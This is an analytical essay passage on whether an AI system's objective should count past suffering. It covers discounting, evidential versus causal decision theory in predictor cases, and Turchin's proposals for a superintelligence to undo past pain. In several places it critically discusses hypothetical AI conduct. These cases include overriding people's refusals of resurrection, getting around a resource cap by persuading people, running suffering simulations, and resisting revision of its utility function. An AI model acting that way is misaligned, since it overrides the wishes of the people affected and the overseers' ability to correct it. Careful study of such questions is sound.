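h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h→A] ≻ C[h→B]

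The symbol ≻ means "is better than", and h·A is history h followed by A. C[h→A] is the set of prospects C, changed so that A follows if h occurs.

For example, suppose a designer tells a relief system to deliver as much food as it can while keeping the overall chance of losing a truck at or below 10%. There is an even chance that a flood has destroyed the bridge. If the bridge is standing, the trip is safe. If it is gone, the truck has to take a mountain road, with a 20% chance of loss. Before the system knows whether the bridge is standing, it plans to send the truck either way, because the overall risk is exactly 10%. If it then learns that the bridge is gone, the risk rises to 20%, so it keeps the truck at home.

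To stick to its plan, the system would have to take the mountain road *because* the bridge might have been standing. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could reject Sequential Consistency, and they note that goals with this kind of constraint violate it. The independence condition implies Sequential Consistency, so an agent that maximises the expected value of any whole-history function satisfies it. Its choices can depend on a famine that happened, but not on one that could have happened and didn't.

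### Policymakers and past satisfaction

The past can also fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. *Discounting the Past* (2021) studies sums that weight an event n steps in the past by γⁿ, as ordinary discounting does for an event n steps in the future. Its example is a politician whose popularity depends on what the public still remembers. A person who discounts in both directions gives most weight to the present, so the weight they give an event rises as it approaches and falls once it has passed.

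The economists Caplin and Leahy apply this pattern to public policy in *The social discount rate* (2004). Governments usually discount the benefits of public investments at the market interest rate, on the grounds that this respects people's preferences. But those are the preferences people have when they spend, and they may later regret having spent so much.

Suppose a woman has 100 units of income to divide between youth and old age, and her savings earn no interest. Within each period, every doubling of her spending is worth the same to her. When young, she gives old age half the weight of youth, so she saves 33. When old, she gives her youth half the weight of the present and wishes she had saved 67. She can no longer act on that wish, so an economist who looks only at her choices won't see it. A policymaker who gives equal weight to her preferences when young and when old would have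 her save 50.

Caplin and Leahy therefore argue that policymakers should be more patient than citizens. They describe citizens' choices as the most short-sighted of the outcomes in which nobody can do better at one time without doing worse at another. Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, tried to measure how much this matters in a model of saving over a lifetime. With the parameter values they considered most plausible, the usual criterion understated the best level of saving by a factor of two.

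That factor depends on how people weigh their past spending, which their choices do not reveal. The argument also gives weight to regret that contains no new information, and a defender of future bias can reasonably ignore such regret. A designer who cares about experienced welfare can reach the same savings of 50 more simply, by adding up the woman's welfare with equal weight for both periods, without asking how she will feel about her youth.

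### Past wishes

Other proposals discount what people wanted in the past. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems follow the "will of humanity", meaning everyone's considered preferences about the future. An appendix suggests that a system could also count humanity's past will, multiplied by a factor α for each step back in time. With α = 0, only present and future wishes count. With α = 0.98 per year, a wish from a century ago has about 13% of its original weight. The paper leaves open whether the dead should count in humanity's *present* will, and for now includes only the living.

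The formula can make the system's priorities change over time. It discounts people's past wishes and allows a separate discount for their expected future wishes. If both factors are 0.9 per year, today's wishes have about 2.9 times the weight of wishes ten years from now. Ten years later, the later wishes have 2.9 times the weight of today's. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to lock in what people want today, perhaps by signing a contract that their children could not break. The relative weights stay constant only if both factors equal 1, their maximum, so that wishes from all dates count equally.

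### A causal agent's shrinking concern

A decision theory may have a similar effect even if the utility function never changes. As time passes, an agent that follows causal decision theory can affect less and less of history. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov writes that such an agent gradually "becomes numb to events outside its future" and so loses part of its values.

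Nesov adds that the agent could rewrite itself to stop losing concern for the past, but could not recover the concern it had already lost. When it rewrites itself, it has no reason to give up anything in the future for the sake of something it no longer cares about. If a relief system rewrote itself on the day its designer switched it on, it would keep its concern for everything that happened from then on, but would not gain any for the famine.

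Nesov's description fits the behaviour of a causal agent that adds up welfare, because past welfare adds the same amount to every option. It fits less well for a causal agent that averages welfare over the whole history. After the first period in the opening example, that agent cannot help the 20 people who lived at welfare 1, but it still adds the 10 new people because those 20 lives count in the average. An agent that cannot affect the past may still give it weight, and with a non-additive function that weight can change what the agent does.

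## An agent whose choice is evidence about past pain

An evidential agent that adds up welfare can ignore past welfare when comparing its options only if its choice is not evidence about that welfare. This condition fails if past pain depended on a reliable prediction of the choice.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take just the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

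Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Someone who takes one box can expect $900,000, and someone who takes both can expect $101,000, so an evidential agent takes one. A causal agent takes both, reasoning that the million is either there or not and that taking both adds $1,000 either way. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers (2020) in which about 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking one box and about 40% towards taking both.

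In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acted yesterday, but you would spend the million tomorrow, so even an agent that cares only about the future cares whether the money is there. If the predictor instead inflicted a pain yesterday that has since ended, only an agent whose utility function counts the past has a reason to care what the predictor did.

### A greater pain behind or a lesser pain ahead

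In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) describes an agent who must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. *Future bias in action*, which he co-wrote, turns the case into a survey question. Aliens called the Predictors abduct you and give you so many electric shocks that you lose count. Before releasing you, they repair all the harm and offer you one last shock, which you may refuse. They predicted your answer before the shocks began, and gave you 10,000 if they expected you to accept or 10,100 if they expected you to refuse.

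Refusing spares you one future shock but is associated with 100 more past ones. If the Predictors never err, an agent with the utility function U = kP + F accepts whenever k is above 0.01. In the survey, one of the Predictors travels back in time to report your choice. Your choice then causally determines how many earlier shocks you received, so causal and evidential agents agree about what to do. They disagree only if the Predictors rely on a forecast.

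A simpler version uses a forecast instead of time travel. An agent chooses between acts A and B after a predictor has forecast its choice. If the predictor expected A, someone suffered 10 units of pain last week, and if it expected B, nobody did. Doing B causes 1 unit of pain tomorrow.

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does A | 10 past, 0 future | 0 past, 0 future |
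| Agent does B | 10 past, 1 future | 0 past, 1 future |

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent chooses. An evidential agent that is also time-neutral (k = 1) scores the acts as follows:

U(A) = −10q

U(B) = −10(1 − q) − 1

B scores higher when 20q is greater than 11, so the agent chooses B when q exceeds 0.55. With q = 0.9, the expected pain is 9 units for A and 2 for B.

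An evidential agent that ignores the past (k = 0) counts only tomorrow's pain. It scores A at 0 and B at −1, so it chooses A however reliable the predictor is.

A causal agent also chooses A, whatever weight it gives the past. Its choice can't affect last week's pain, so the agent uses the same probability p of that pain for both acts. A scores −10kp and B scores −10kp − 1, which puts A ahead by 1. The agent would still choose A if it averaged welfare or put a bound on the total, because A leaves less pain than B whatever happened last week.

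For an evidential agent that gives past pain a weight between 0 and 1, the condition for choosing B becomes

q > 1/2 + 1/(20k)

| Weight on past pain (k) | Accuracy above which the agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.125 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 or less | None |

The same limit of 0.1 came up in the case of Parfit's patient, who hoped that his ten-hour operation was already over. If he followed evidential decision theory and the predictor were perfect, he would act on that hope by choosing ten units of past pain over one unit of future pain.

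An evidential agent's decision depends on how far its choice shifts the probability of the past pain, and a predictor's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to that shift. Suppose 90% of agents do A and the predictor expects A every time. It is right 90% of the time, but the pain occurred in every case, so doing B is no evidence that it didn't. If B adds c units of future pain and the past pain was D units, the agent does B when the shift in probability is greater than c/(kD).

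In the example with 10 units and 1 unit, the agents choose as follows:

| | Past pain counts in full (k = 1) | Past pain counts half (k = 0.5) | Past pain ignored (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | B if q > 0.55 | B if q > 0.60 | A |
| Causal agent | A | A | A |

Adding a term for past suffering to a causal agent's utility function doesn't change its choice here, and neither does switching a forward-looking agent from causal to evidential decision theory. A designer who wants the system to choose B has to make both changes.

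Tarsney uses his case to challenge a common defence of future bias, the claim that it is a useful rule of thumb for creatures that cannot affect the past. He argues that this defence fails if the bias can affect what an agent does. The other standard defence relies on the passage of time, which the B-theory rejects. He concludes that people who accept the B-theory may have to substantially revise their attitudes to past and future pain. A defender could reply that a rule of thumb may still be useful if it goes wrong only in cases that almost nobody meets. That reply would be weaker for an AI system whose developers and users can run copies to see what it will do.

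In *Future bias in action*, Kauppinen holds that future bias is irrational whenever it would influence a choice. A designer could follow him by setting k to 0 when the system's choice has no bearing on the past and to 1 when it does. But an additive system with k = 1 throughout would make the same choices, because kP cancels whenever the choice has no bearing on the past, so for such a system Kauppinen's view amounts to time-neutrality.

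The survey suggests that many people fall somewhere in between. The researchers kept 743 of 1,462 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because those participants had failed a comprehension question. Future bias was weaker when refusing the last shock meant 99 more shocks in total than it was when the totals were equal. So at least some participants discounted past shocks without ignoring them.

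### The charge of managing the news

Causal theorists object that an agent that chooses B is only managing the news, because B is a welcome sign about last week but does nothing to improve it. A nurse who was on duty last week would know whether the pain occurred. She would advise A in either case, because B would add a unit of pain. The agent knows this without asking her, so choosing B seems perverse.

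*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness", or how good the news of it would be, from its "efficacy", or how much good it would bring about. In the example, B is more auspicious, but A has greater efficacy. Joyce thinks a causal agent may wish it were the kind of agent that does B, but should choose by efficacy. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, saw no such difference for someone still deliberating, because "he makes the news."

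Surveys do little to settle this. In the first of two experiments in the same paper, participants could take or refuse $1,000 after a machine had predicted their answer, and 84 of 99 refused, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, the researchers explained that the machine relied on information gathered beforehand and asked participants about the outcomes in which it was wrong, and only 31 of 92 refused. The researchers suspect that many people treat any very strong correlation as a causal link. If so, people who take one box may be reasoning causally from a mistaken premise, and their answers are poor evidence for evidential decision theory.

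Few participants drew Joyce's distinction either. In the second experiment, 61 people took the $1,000, and 56 of them would also have preferred to learn that they had taken it, even though refusing would have been a sign that they were rich. The researchers also expected future bias to be more common among people who took the money, but they found no association in either experiment. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a weak association. Still, a designer who trains a system on people's judgments cannot infer the system's treatment of the past from its decision theory, and the system could fall in any cell of the table above.

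Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* makes the causal view look bad. The university has electrical outlets that predict whether a person will touch them. If an outlet predicted a touch, touching it gives a regular shock and leaving it alone leads to a worse one. If it predicted no touch, touching it plays a nice melody and leaving it alone does nothing. Touching is better in both cases, so a character named Causey touches an outlet and gets a shock, while his companion Neutra walks past. The shocks come after the choice, so even an evidential agent with k = 0 would leave the outlets alone. The same agent would choose A in the example with last week's pain.

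Agents that choose B also do better in that example, averaging 2 units of pain instead of 9. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave these agents a better past, and that no agent could have improved its own past by choosing B. This seems right, but it leaves a problem with the causal agent's calculation. Suppose the agent expects to do A and so thinks it 90% likely that last week's pain occurred. It scores A at −9 and B at −10, so it rejects B. But if it did B, it should expect only 2 units of pain, and would no longer believe the −10 that led it to reject B.

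Some philosophers think neither theory is right in every case. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, while examples by Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory. On his account, an option is better the more probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. The decision does not causally affect last week's pain, so an agent built on Kment's account would presumably choose A.

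### The same program at two times

Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* answers the charge of managing the news with a case that has no predictor. A deterministic AI system and its exact copy, each caring only about its own money, are in identical, distant rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. A causal agent takes the thousand because it can't causally affect its copy's choice. But the two systems run the same program on the same inputs, so they must make the same choice. Either both get a million or both get a thousand, yet the causal agent reasons as if it could do one thing while its copy did the other.

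The copies can also run at different times. Suppose someone stores a copy of the system on Monday, and the system makes its choice on Friday. Its state on Monday and its program already determine what it will do. If it sends the money on Friday, the stored copy will also send the money when run later with the same inputs. Carlsmith claims only that the system decides on Friday what was true of Monday's program all along, not that its choice changes anything about Monday. He compares this with ordinary choices in a deterministic world, where people decide on a future that the past has already fixed.

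One reply to Carlsmith accepts his verdict about the copies but denies that anyone influences the past. If the same decision procedure runs on Monday and on Friday, each run affects only what comes after it. Some of what comes after Monday's run is in Friday's past, so Friday's choice seems to have affected the past. Nothing that happened before the first run depends on the procedure. A predictor that correctly works out what the procedure would do counts as running it, so the procedure had already run when the predictor filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

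The procedure may be much smaller than the whole agent. It is easier to predict whether someone will take one box than what they would draw on a blank sheet of paper, because the drawing depends on many more details about them. Functional decision theory, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists as an alternative to the evidential theory, relies on this kind of "algorithmic" dependence. A functional agent chooses B in the example if it gives past pain enough weight and the predictor modelled its procedure accurately enough.

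A relief system could meet a predictor of this kind. Suppose a donor ran a copy of the system last autumn and asked the copy whether it would pay into the donor's fund in spring. The donor sent grain to a remote village only if the copy said it would pay. If the grain didn't arrive, the villagers suffered 10 units of hunger over the winter. Paying now would make people in the district suffer 1 unit. The road is still closed, so the system doesn't know whether the grain arrived. A time-neutral evidential system pays if it thinks there is more than a 55% chance that the copy's answer matches its own.

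An exact copy that received the same information would almost certainly make the same choice. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, which can remove the correlation between the two choices. If the system already knows that a random draw leads it to pay in 60% of cases, its own draw is no evidence about the copy's. An earlier version of the system, with different weights, might still agree with it on a simple question like this one, and 55% is a low threshold. On a complicated budget with hundreds of entries, the two versions would probably reach different results, so the later choice would be weaker evidence about the earlier one.

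The system's choice is also evidence only about things it does not already know. If the road opens and the system reads the village's records, it learns whether the villagers went hungry. Paying would then tell it nothing more about the winter, so an evidential system keeps the money whatever the records show. But a donor whose forecasts are 90% accurate will usually have foreseen this refusal and sent no grain. A system that knows it will read the records should therefore expect 9 units of pain, compared with 2 if it pays without reading them. It would accept up to 7 units of additional future pain to keep the records closed, whereas an agent that maximises average welfare may give something up to learn about the past.

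Carlsmith suspects that an attractive theory would require something like following the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before it had certain information. A relief system that does this takes 1 unit of welfare from living people whatever the records contain, so it has no reason to avoid them. But if the donor's forecasts are right 90% of the time, then in one case in ten the system takes that unit when it knows for certain that the villagers went hungry anyway. Carlsmith does not think such a result is decisive against the theory, though a relief agency might find it hard to defend to the people who lost welfare.

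### Suffering from before the first copy

The district's famine ended long before anyone ran the relief system or modelled its decisions. If the reply to Carlsmith is right, nothing about the famine depends on what the system's procedure does, even if the records are incomplete. The same would be true of the suffering of animals millions of years ago.

The relief system's choice may reveal little about the choice of a farmer who decided during the famine whether to share grain, because the two could easily reach the same answer in different ways. The system's procedure could be very simple and much older than the machine, and the farmer may also have weighed a small loss against a neighbour's life. But people usually make such decisions through a mixture of habit, feeling and argument that is particular to them.

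Evidential decision theory has no such starting date, because it also counts correlations that arise when the past shapes the agent. Suppose developers trained the relief system on letters and diaries from the district. If the system tends to be generous, that is slight evidence that the people who wrote them were generous too, and that they shared more food during the famine. The system's choice is then evidence about what happened a century ago, even though nobody at the time had run or predicted its program.

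Even a slight correlation may be enough to change the agent's choice, because past suffering is so large. In an earlier example, the famine was equally likely to have caused a trillion units of suffering or two billion, and the clinic was worth 20 units more than the wells. An evidential system with k = 1 would switch to the wells if choosing them made the milder famine more probable by about one part in 50 billion. Nobody can estimate correlations that precisely, so errors in the estimate would determine how the district spent its money.

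The system could reduce the problem by examining itself first. If it already knows how generous its training has made it, its choice between the clinic and the wells adds little to what it knows about the diarists. But with a trillion units at stake, the system could safely ignore the remaining correlation only if it were almost exactly zero.

The charge of managing the news is convincing in the famine case, because the machine was trained on diaries of the famine and its later payment for wells did not give anyone in it more food. The charge is less convincing in the donor's case, where the villagers' hunger depended on what the system's own procedure did when the donor ran it. A designer who accepts this distinction could combine k = 1 with functional decision theory, and the system would pay the donor and still fund the clinic. For a system that uses evidential decision theory, k = 0 looks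 safer, although the system would then refuse the donor.

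## A superintelligence told to undo past suffering

In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin wants a future AI system to try to undo past suffering. By contrast, an evidential agent may treat its choice as a sign that less suffering occurred, but it does not try to change the past. Turchin recalls a fire in which a girl burned to death behind barred windows, and asks what anyone could still do about pain like hers. He proposes two methods that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could use. He concludes that people should include curing past suffering among the possible goals of a singleton, a global AI system that irreversibly becomes the world's government.

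### Copying the next moment

Turchin's main method works on observer-moments, brief stretches of one person's experience. Suppose a woman in the famine is in agony at step t and will still be in agony at step t + 1. Long afterwards, a superintelligence creates 1,000 copies of her as she would have been at t + 1 if the pain had stopped. Each copy remembers the agony, so by Turchin's criterion it is a continuation of her. She therefore has 1,001 next moments, only one of which is painful. If she should consider herself equally likely to experience each of them, her chance of relief is 1000/1001, or about 99.9% (the paper misprints it as "0.999%").

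The system then gives each copy an increasingly happy life and may merge some of the copies later to save computing power. The original woman is still in pain at t + 1, so the system repeats the procedure for that moment and for every painful moment after it.

Creating a thousand lives for each moment of pain would take a lot of resources. To use fewer, Turchin would treat only unbearable pain, which he defines roughly as pain that would make suicide rational. He also suggests creating just one copy per step. The sufferer then has an even chance of staying in the original life at each step, and the chance of still being in it after ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

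This saving looks illusory. After ten steps there are eleven people, the original and ten copies. Turchin assumes elsewhere in the paper that only the number of copies matters, which makes the chance of being the original 1 in 11. On that assumption, a 1 in 1,024 chance would require 1,023 copies, slightly more than in the resource-intensive version.

### Finding the dead

The famine's victims left too few records for the system to identify whose moments to copy. Turchin proposes generating every possible mind. He builds on a thought experiment by Paul Almond, in which a technician tries to recreate a lost brain scan by filling a file with random bits. If the scan is 10¹⁵ bits long, the chance of getting it exactly right is 1 in 2 to the power 10¹⁵, and nearly all the other results are gibberish or damaged minds. Turchin would therefore start from a general model of the human mind, add whatever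 the records contain, and leave only the unknown details to chance.

An attempt to recreate a dead person may still produce the wrong one. In the forum post *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, Bob wants his dead friend John back but can't remember whether his surname was Smith or Simpson. He tosses a quantum coin and creates John Simpson, though his friend was John Smith. In another universe, a second Bob has lost a John Simpson and may create John Smith after his own toss. If enough Bobs do this, each dead friend is recreated once on average, though often in the wrong universe. *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead* (Perry, 2013) had already proposed a similar scheme, which fills gaps in the historical record with "informed guesswork."

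The Bobs cannot contact one another, so each has to assume that similar minds elsewhere will decide as he does, much as an evidential agent would. A Bob could also skip the work and hope that the others do it. One commenter on the post raised the problem of consent, since some versions of a person will have agreed to resurrection and others will have forbidden it. Turchin replied that the system could leave out those who refused. In *You Only Live Twice*, however, he suggests that an AI system should perhaps not take a refusal literally, because a person whom benevolent systems don't resurrect is relatively more likely to be resurrected by a malevolent one. This reasoning would let the system override almost anyone who objected.

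### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on several controversial claims:

- A copy of a person is that person, because memory alone links one moment of a life to the next.
- People should reason as if they were a random pick from all their copies, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption.
- AI systems can generate every possible mind, and between them have enough computing power to do so.
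- Benevolent AI systems in separate universes cooperate without contact, and far outnumber any malevolent ones that want to torture people.

Turchin suggests that a sufferer who is unsure about the philosophy could still give the plan a 10% to 50% chance of working. That seems high. If the four claims were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true.

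Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives the best-known argument for treating copies equally. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, with the same memories and experiences, and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

In Elga's argument, experimenters duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, then toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, since he has learned nothing about the coin. From this he concludes that someone who could be either Al or the duplicate should consider the two equally likely. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the argument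 is circular. Someone who started out 90% sure of being Al would give heads a 50% chance on waking, so Elga's 10% is right only for someone who already considers the two equally likely. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are equal.

Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable. At t + 1, the famine victim can tell that she is not one of the relieved copies, because she is still in agony. Turchin needs a further principle about what she should have expected, a moment earlier, to experience next.

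*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) argues that physics can describe every copy of a person without determining what that person should expect to experience. On Müller's theory, the number of copies does not settle the matter either. A person will probably experience next whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from their present state. For a woman who has been hungry for weeks, that is presumably more hunger, however many relieved copies exist elsewhere. Müller's theory is speculative too, and its existing mathematical model cannot represent forgetting. But it shows that Turchin's 99.9% comes from a disputed way of counting.

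### Whether anyone suffers less

Turchin first published the plan in a September 2018 forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. In that version, the superintelligence copied the moment of agony itself and then relieved the copies. The sufferer could not tell whether she was the original, so Elga's principle applied more directly. But every copy was also in agony, which Turchin admitted would multiply total suffering by 1,000. He suggested discounting very short pains because people can bear a tenth of a second of almost anything.

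Commenters were not persuaded. One replied that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a whole second. Another wrote that something may have "gone terribly wrong" if preventing suffering requires simulating huge numbers of people in agony. In reply, Turchin proposed copying only the next moment, after the pain has stopped. The later paper adopts this change and says his peers were right to reject the first version.

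The table compares the options for a woman who suffers 10 units at step t and will suffer another 10 at t + 1. It assumes that the copies feel no pain at t + 1.

| | Total suffering | Chance of pain at t + 1, counting copies equally |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 100% |
| 2018 plan: copy the agony, then relieve the copies | 10,020 | 0.1% |
| Revised plan: copy only the relief | 20 | 0.1% |
| Give the woman a painkiller before t + 1 | 10 | 0% |

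The revised plan creates no new agony but doesn't remove any either. Turchin accepted in the discussion that a "total utilitarian will not feel the difference." He still thought the plan would save each sufferer from her own point of view, and that it would add happiness, because few moments are happier than the one when terrible pain stops.

An additive function counts that happiness, but it would count the same happiness in anyone else. A commenter pointed out that the system could instead create new people with happy lives, or people who falsely believe they have just been rescued. Turchin answers a similar objection in *You Only Live Twice* by observing that society cares for terminally ill patients even though having healthy children would be cheaper. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, because care improves the patient's own life, while the woman in the famine goes hungry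 for just as long as before unless the copies really are her.

Turchin's plan leaves the past term P unchanged, and the copies' happiness counts toward F. A designer who adds P to a sum of welfare would therefore not be telling the system to carry out the plan. The plan makes sense only for an objective that measures the *share* of a person's next moments that are painful.

Such an objective is seriously flawed because, with enough copies, it ranks leaving someone in agony almost as highly as giving her a painkiller. A torturer with a copying machine could torture a prisoner for an hour, create 1,000 comfortable continuations for each moment, and claim to have removed 99.9% of the torture.

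### Time travel

Turchin's other method would send help into the past through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between distant parts of space and time. He expects any wormhole to be too narrow for anything larger than a single nanobot. The nanobot would copy itself, travel to Earth, and hide its copies in people's brains, where they would switch off unbearable pain. They would have to stay hidden to avoid preventing the events that led to their own creation. Unlike the copying plan, this would prevent the original pain, if it worked on the actual past. But Turchin concedes that small changes to history seem inevitable and that the nanobots would save "the past of some other similar world." In that case the district's famine would still have happened. If a system could change its own past, what it did would depend on which of Kahane's two standpoints it took. A system that maximised total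 welfare might go back far enough to replace everyone who has ever lived with happier people, while a person-centred one would try to spare the people who actually suffered.

### When a tiny chance is enough

Neither method looks likely to work, but an agent that maximises expected value may pursue an unlikely method if the stakes are high enough. Let L be the amount of past suffering that a project might undo, p its chance of success, and C the welfare that the agent would have to give up. If past suffering has weight k, the agent goes ahead when

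p × k × L > C, or p > C/(kL)

On the earlier assumption that past vertebrates' lives were slightly bad on average, undoing the net loss would be worth about 5 × 10¹⁸ units. With k = 1, the agent would accept these sacrifices:

| What the agent gives up | Value | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic in the relief district | 120 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁰ people's welfare, at 1 unit each | 10¹⁰ | 1 in 500 million |
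| 10¹⁷ good future lives, at 1 unit each | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 50 |

A smaller weight on the past gives little protection. With k = 0.01, a 1 in 5 million chance would still justify sacrificing the welfare of 10¹⁰ people. With k = 1 and a 10% chance that Turchin's plan works (the lower end of his estimate), the agent would give up all 10¹⁷ future lives, provided its objective credited the plan with undoing the suffering. Turchin also wants to save every possible mind, which makes L so large that almost any chance would justify the sacrifice.

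This undermines Tomasik's claim that a term for past suffering changes nothing if nobody can affect the past. The claim holds for an agent that is certain nobody can, but an agent that sees even a remote chance of affecting the past can have a reason to devote nearly all its resources to trying.

A project might also make the past worse, which could partly offset its chance of undoing the suffering. Suppose the agent estimates that a project has a three-in-a-billion chance of undoing the suffering and a two-in-a-billion chance of doubling it. The net chance is one in a billion, too low to justify sacrificing 10¹⁰ people's welfare. But the agent would then have a strong reason to fund research into which result was more likely, and that research could also take resources from the clinic.

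Turchin acknowledges many of these drawbacks. He writes that benevolent systems would have to use almost all the resources of the observable universe to outdo malevolent ones, and might still lose. They might also prevent alien civilisations from ever arising, and they would give up the chance to create many happier people.

Turchin warns that mistakes could cause the very suffering the plan is meant to prevent. The difference between his two versions shows how easily this could happen. A system that copied step t instead of t + 1 would create 1,000 new moments of agony for every old one. A system might also be wrong about what benefits people. He therefore advises against making any AI system carry out the plan before it is superintelligent and has proved benevolent.

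### Recreating pain in order to study it

An agent could add to suffering without trying to change the past. To find out how bad a past famine was, it might simulate the victims in such detail that the simulations suffer too. Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime." An agent that averages welfare over all of history might have a strong motive to do such research, because its choices can depend on how well people in the past lived.

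Nobody knows whether a detailed simulation would feel anything, but there could be so many simulations that even a small chance is serious. If there is a 1% chance that they feel what the victims felt, a million simulations of one victim's life carry the same expected suffering as 10,000 real lives like hers.

Turchin addresses this problem in *You Only Live Twice*, where he proposes bringing back the dead by simulating the whole of human history. The AI system would gather records and DNA, run history forward, save each mind at the moment of death, and move it to a pleasant afterlife. During unbearable pain, the system would switch off the person's experience and estimate how the pain would have affected them. Turchin would set the threshold very high, at pain such as that of burning to death, so people would presumably still experience months of ordinary hunger. *Simulation Typology and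 Termination Risks* (2019), which he co-wrote, suggests that a benevolent AI system might run simulations of the past with the same safeguard.

The safeguard makes the copies less accurate. In Turchin's example, someone has a toothache all night and then decides whether to pay for an implant. The system can simulate the whole night to learn the decision, or skip the pain and choose at random. He also notes that if the system could predict people's later states of mind without running the simulation, it would not need to run it.

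Müller's theory gives an unusual reason to doubt that simulations create sufferers. His earlier paper, *Law without law* (2017), argues that observers are abstract structures, so starting a simulation does not create one and stopping it does not kill one. The paper leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer would make suffering likelier for someone. A designer would be unwise to rely on such a disputed theory when being wrong could mean millions of lives of pain.

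A forward-looking utility function that counts simulated beings already discourages this research, because their pain is still in the future when the agent decides whether to run the simulation. Adding a term for past suffering can weaken that protection, because the agent may accept a great deal of new suffering for a small chance to undo even more past suffering.

### Limiting what the agent counts

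A designer could prevent most of these problems by having the objective count only welfare after a fixed date, such as the day the system starts. The famine and the dinosaurs would then not count, whatever the agent believed about wormholes. Unlike a function that counts only future welfare, this one still counts the years after the fixed date once they have passed, so a system that averages welfare would not reverse its plans merely because time had passed.

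Hibbard proposes a similar rule based on people instead of dates. His agent judges future outcomes by the values of the people alive when it chooses. If it also used the values of people born later, it would have a motive to create people who were easy to satisfy. When one of the people alive at that time dies, Hibbard sets that person's utility to zero instead of removing them, which keeps the agent's choices consistent. A designer could not safely set the utility of the dead to zero in an objective that scores suffering as negative, because the death of anyone with a score below zero would then count as an improvement.

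The fixed date has costs of its own:

- **Lost opportunities.** If someone did discover a way to prevent past suffering, the agent would have no reason to use it.
- **No protection for the past.** An agent that could change the past would accept any amount of extra suffering before the date in return for a slight benefit after it.
- **Incomplete lives.** The function would leave out Mina's childhood hunger, which a lifetime prioritarian thinks should affect who gets food today.
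- **A growing past.** After a century of operation, the agent would have a hundred years of suffering that it might want to undo. Moving the date forward would remove it, but could also reverse the agent's plans.

The second drawback matters only if the past can change, and there is no good evidence that it can. The third arises today, but a designer could reduce it by counting the whole lives of everyone alive on the starting date. This would put those people's pasts back into the utility function but still exclude anyone who died before that date.

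In the forum discussion, Turchin suggested capping the resources that a system may devote to past suffering. A cap of 1% would leave the relief district nearly all of its budget. But 1% of a galaxy's resources could still run an enormous number of harmful simulations, so the designer would need a separate rule against those. The agent would also have a reason to get around the cap, for instance by persuading people to fund the research themselves.

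Turchin's advice to wait for a system of proven benevolence fits poorly with giving the goal to a singleton, because the goal would be hard to remove. It would be safer to leave past suffering out at first and let people add it if someone found a method that worked. An agent may resist such a change, because its current objective gives it no reason to adopt a different one. Hibbard addresses the general problem by building periodic revision of the utility function into the agent's definition, so that it happens whether or not the current function favours it. The agent might still foresee the revision and commit its resources beforehand.
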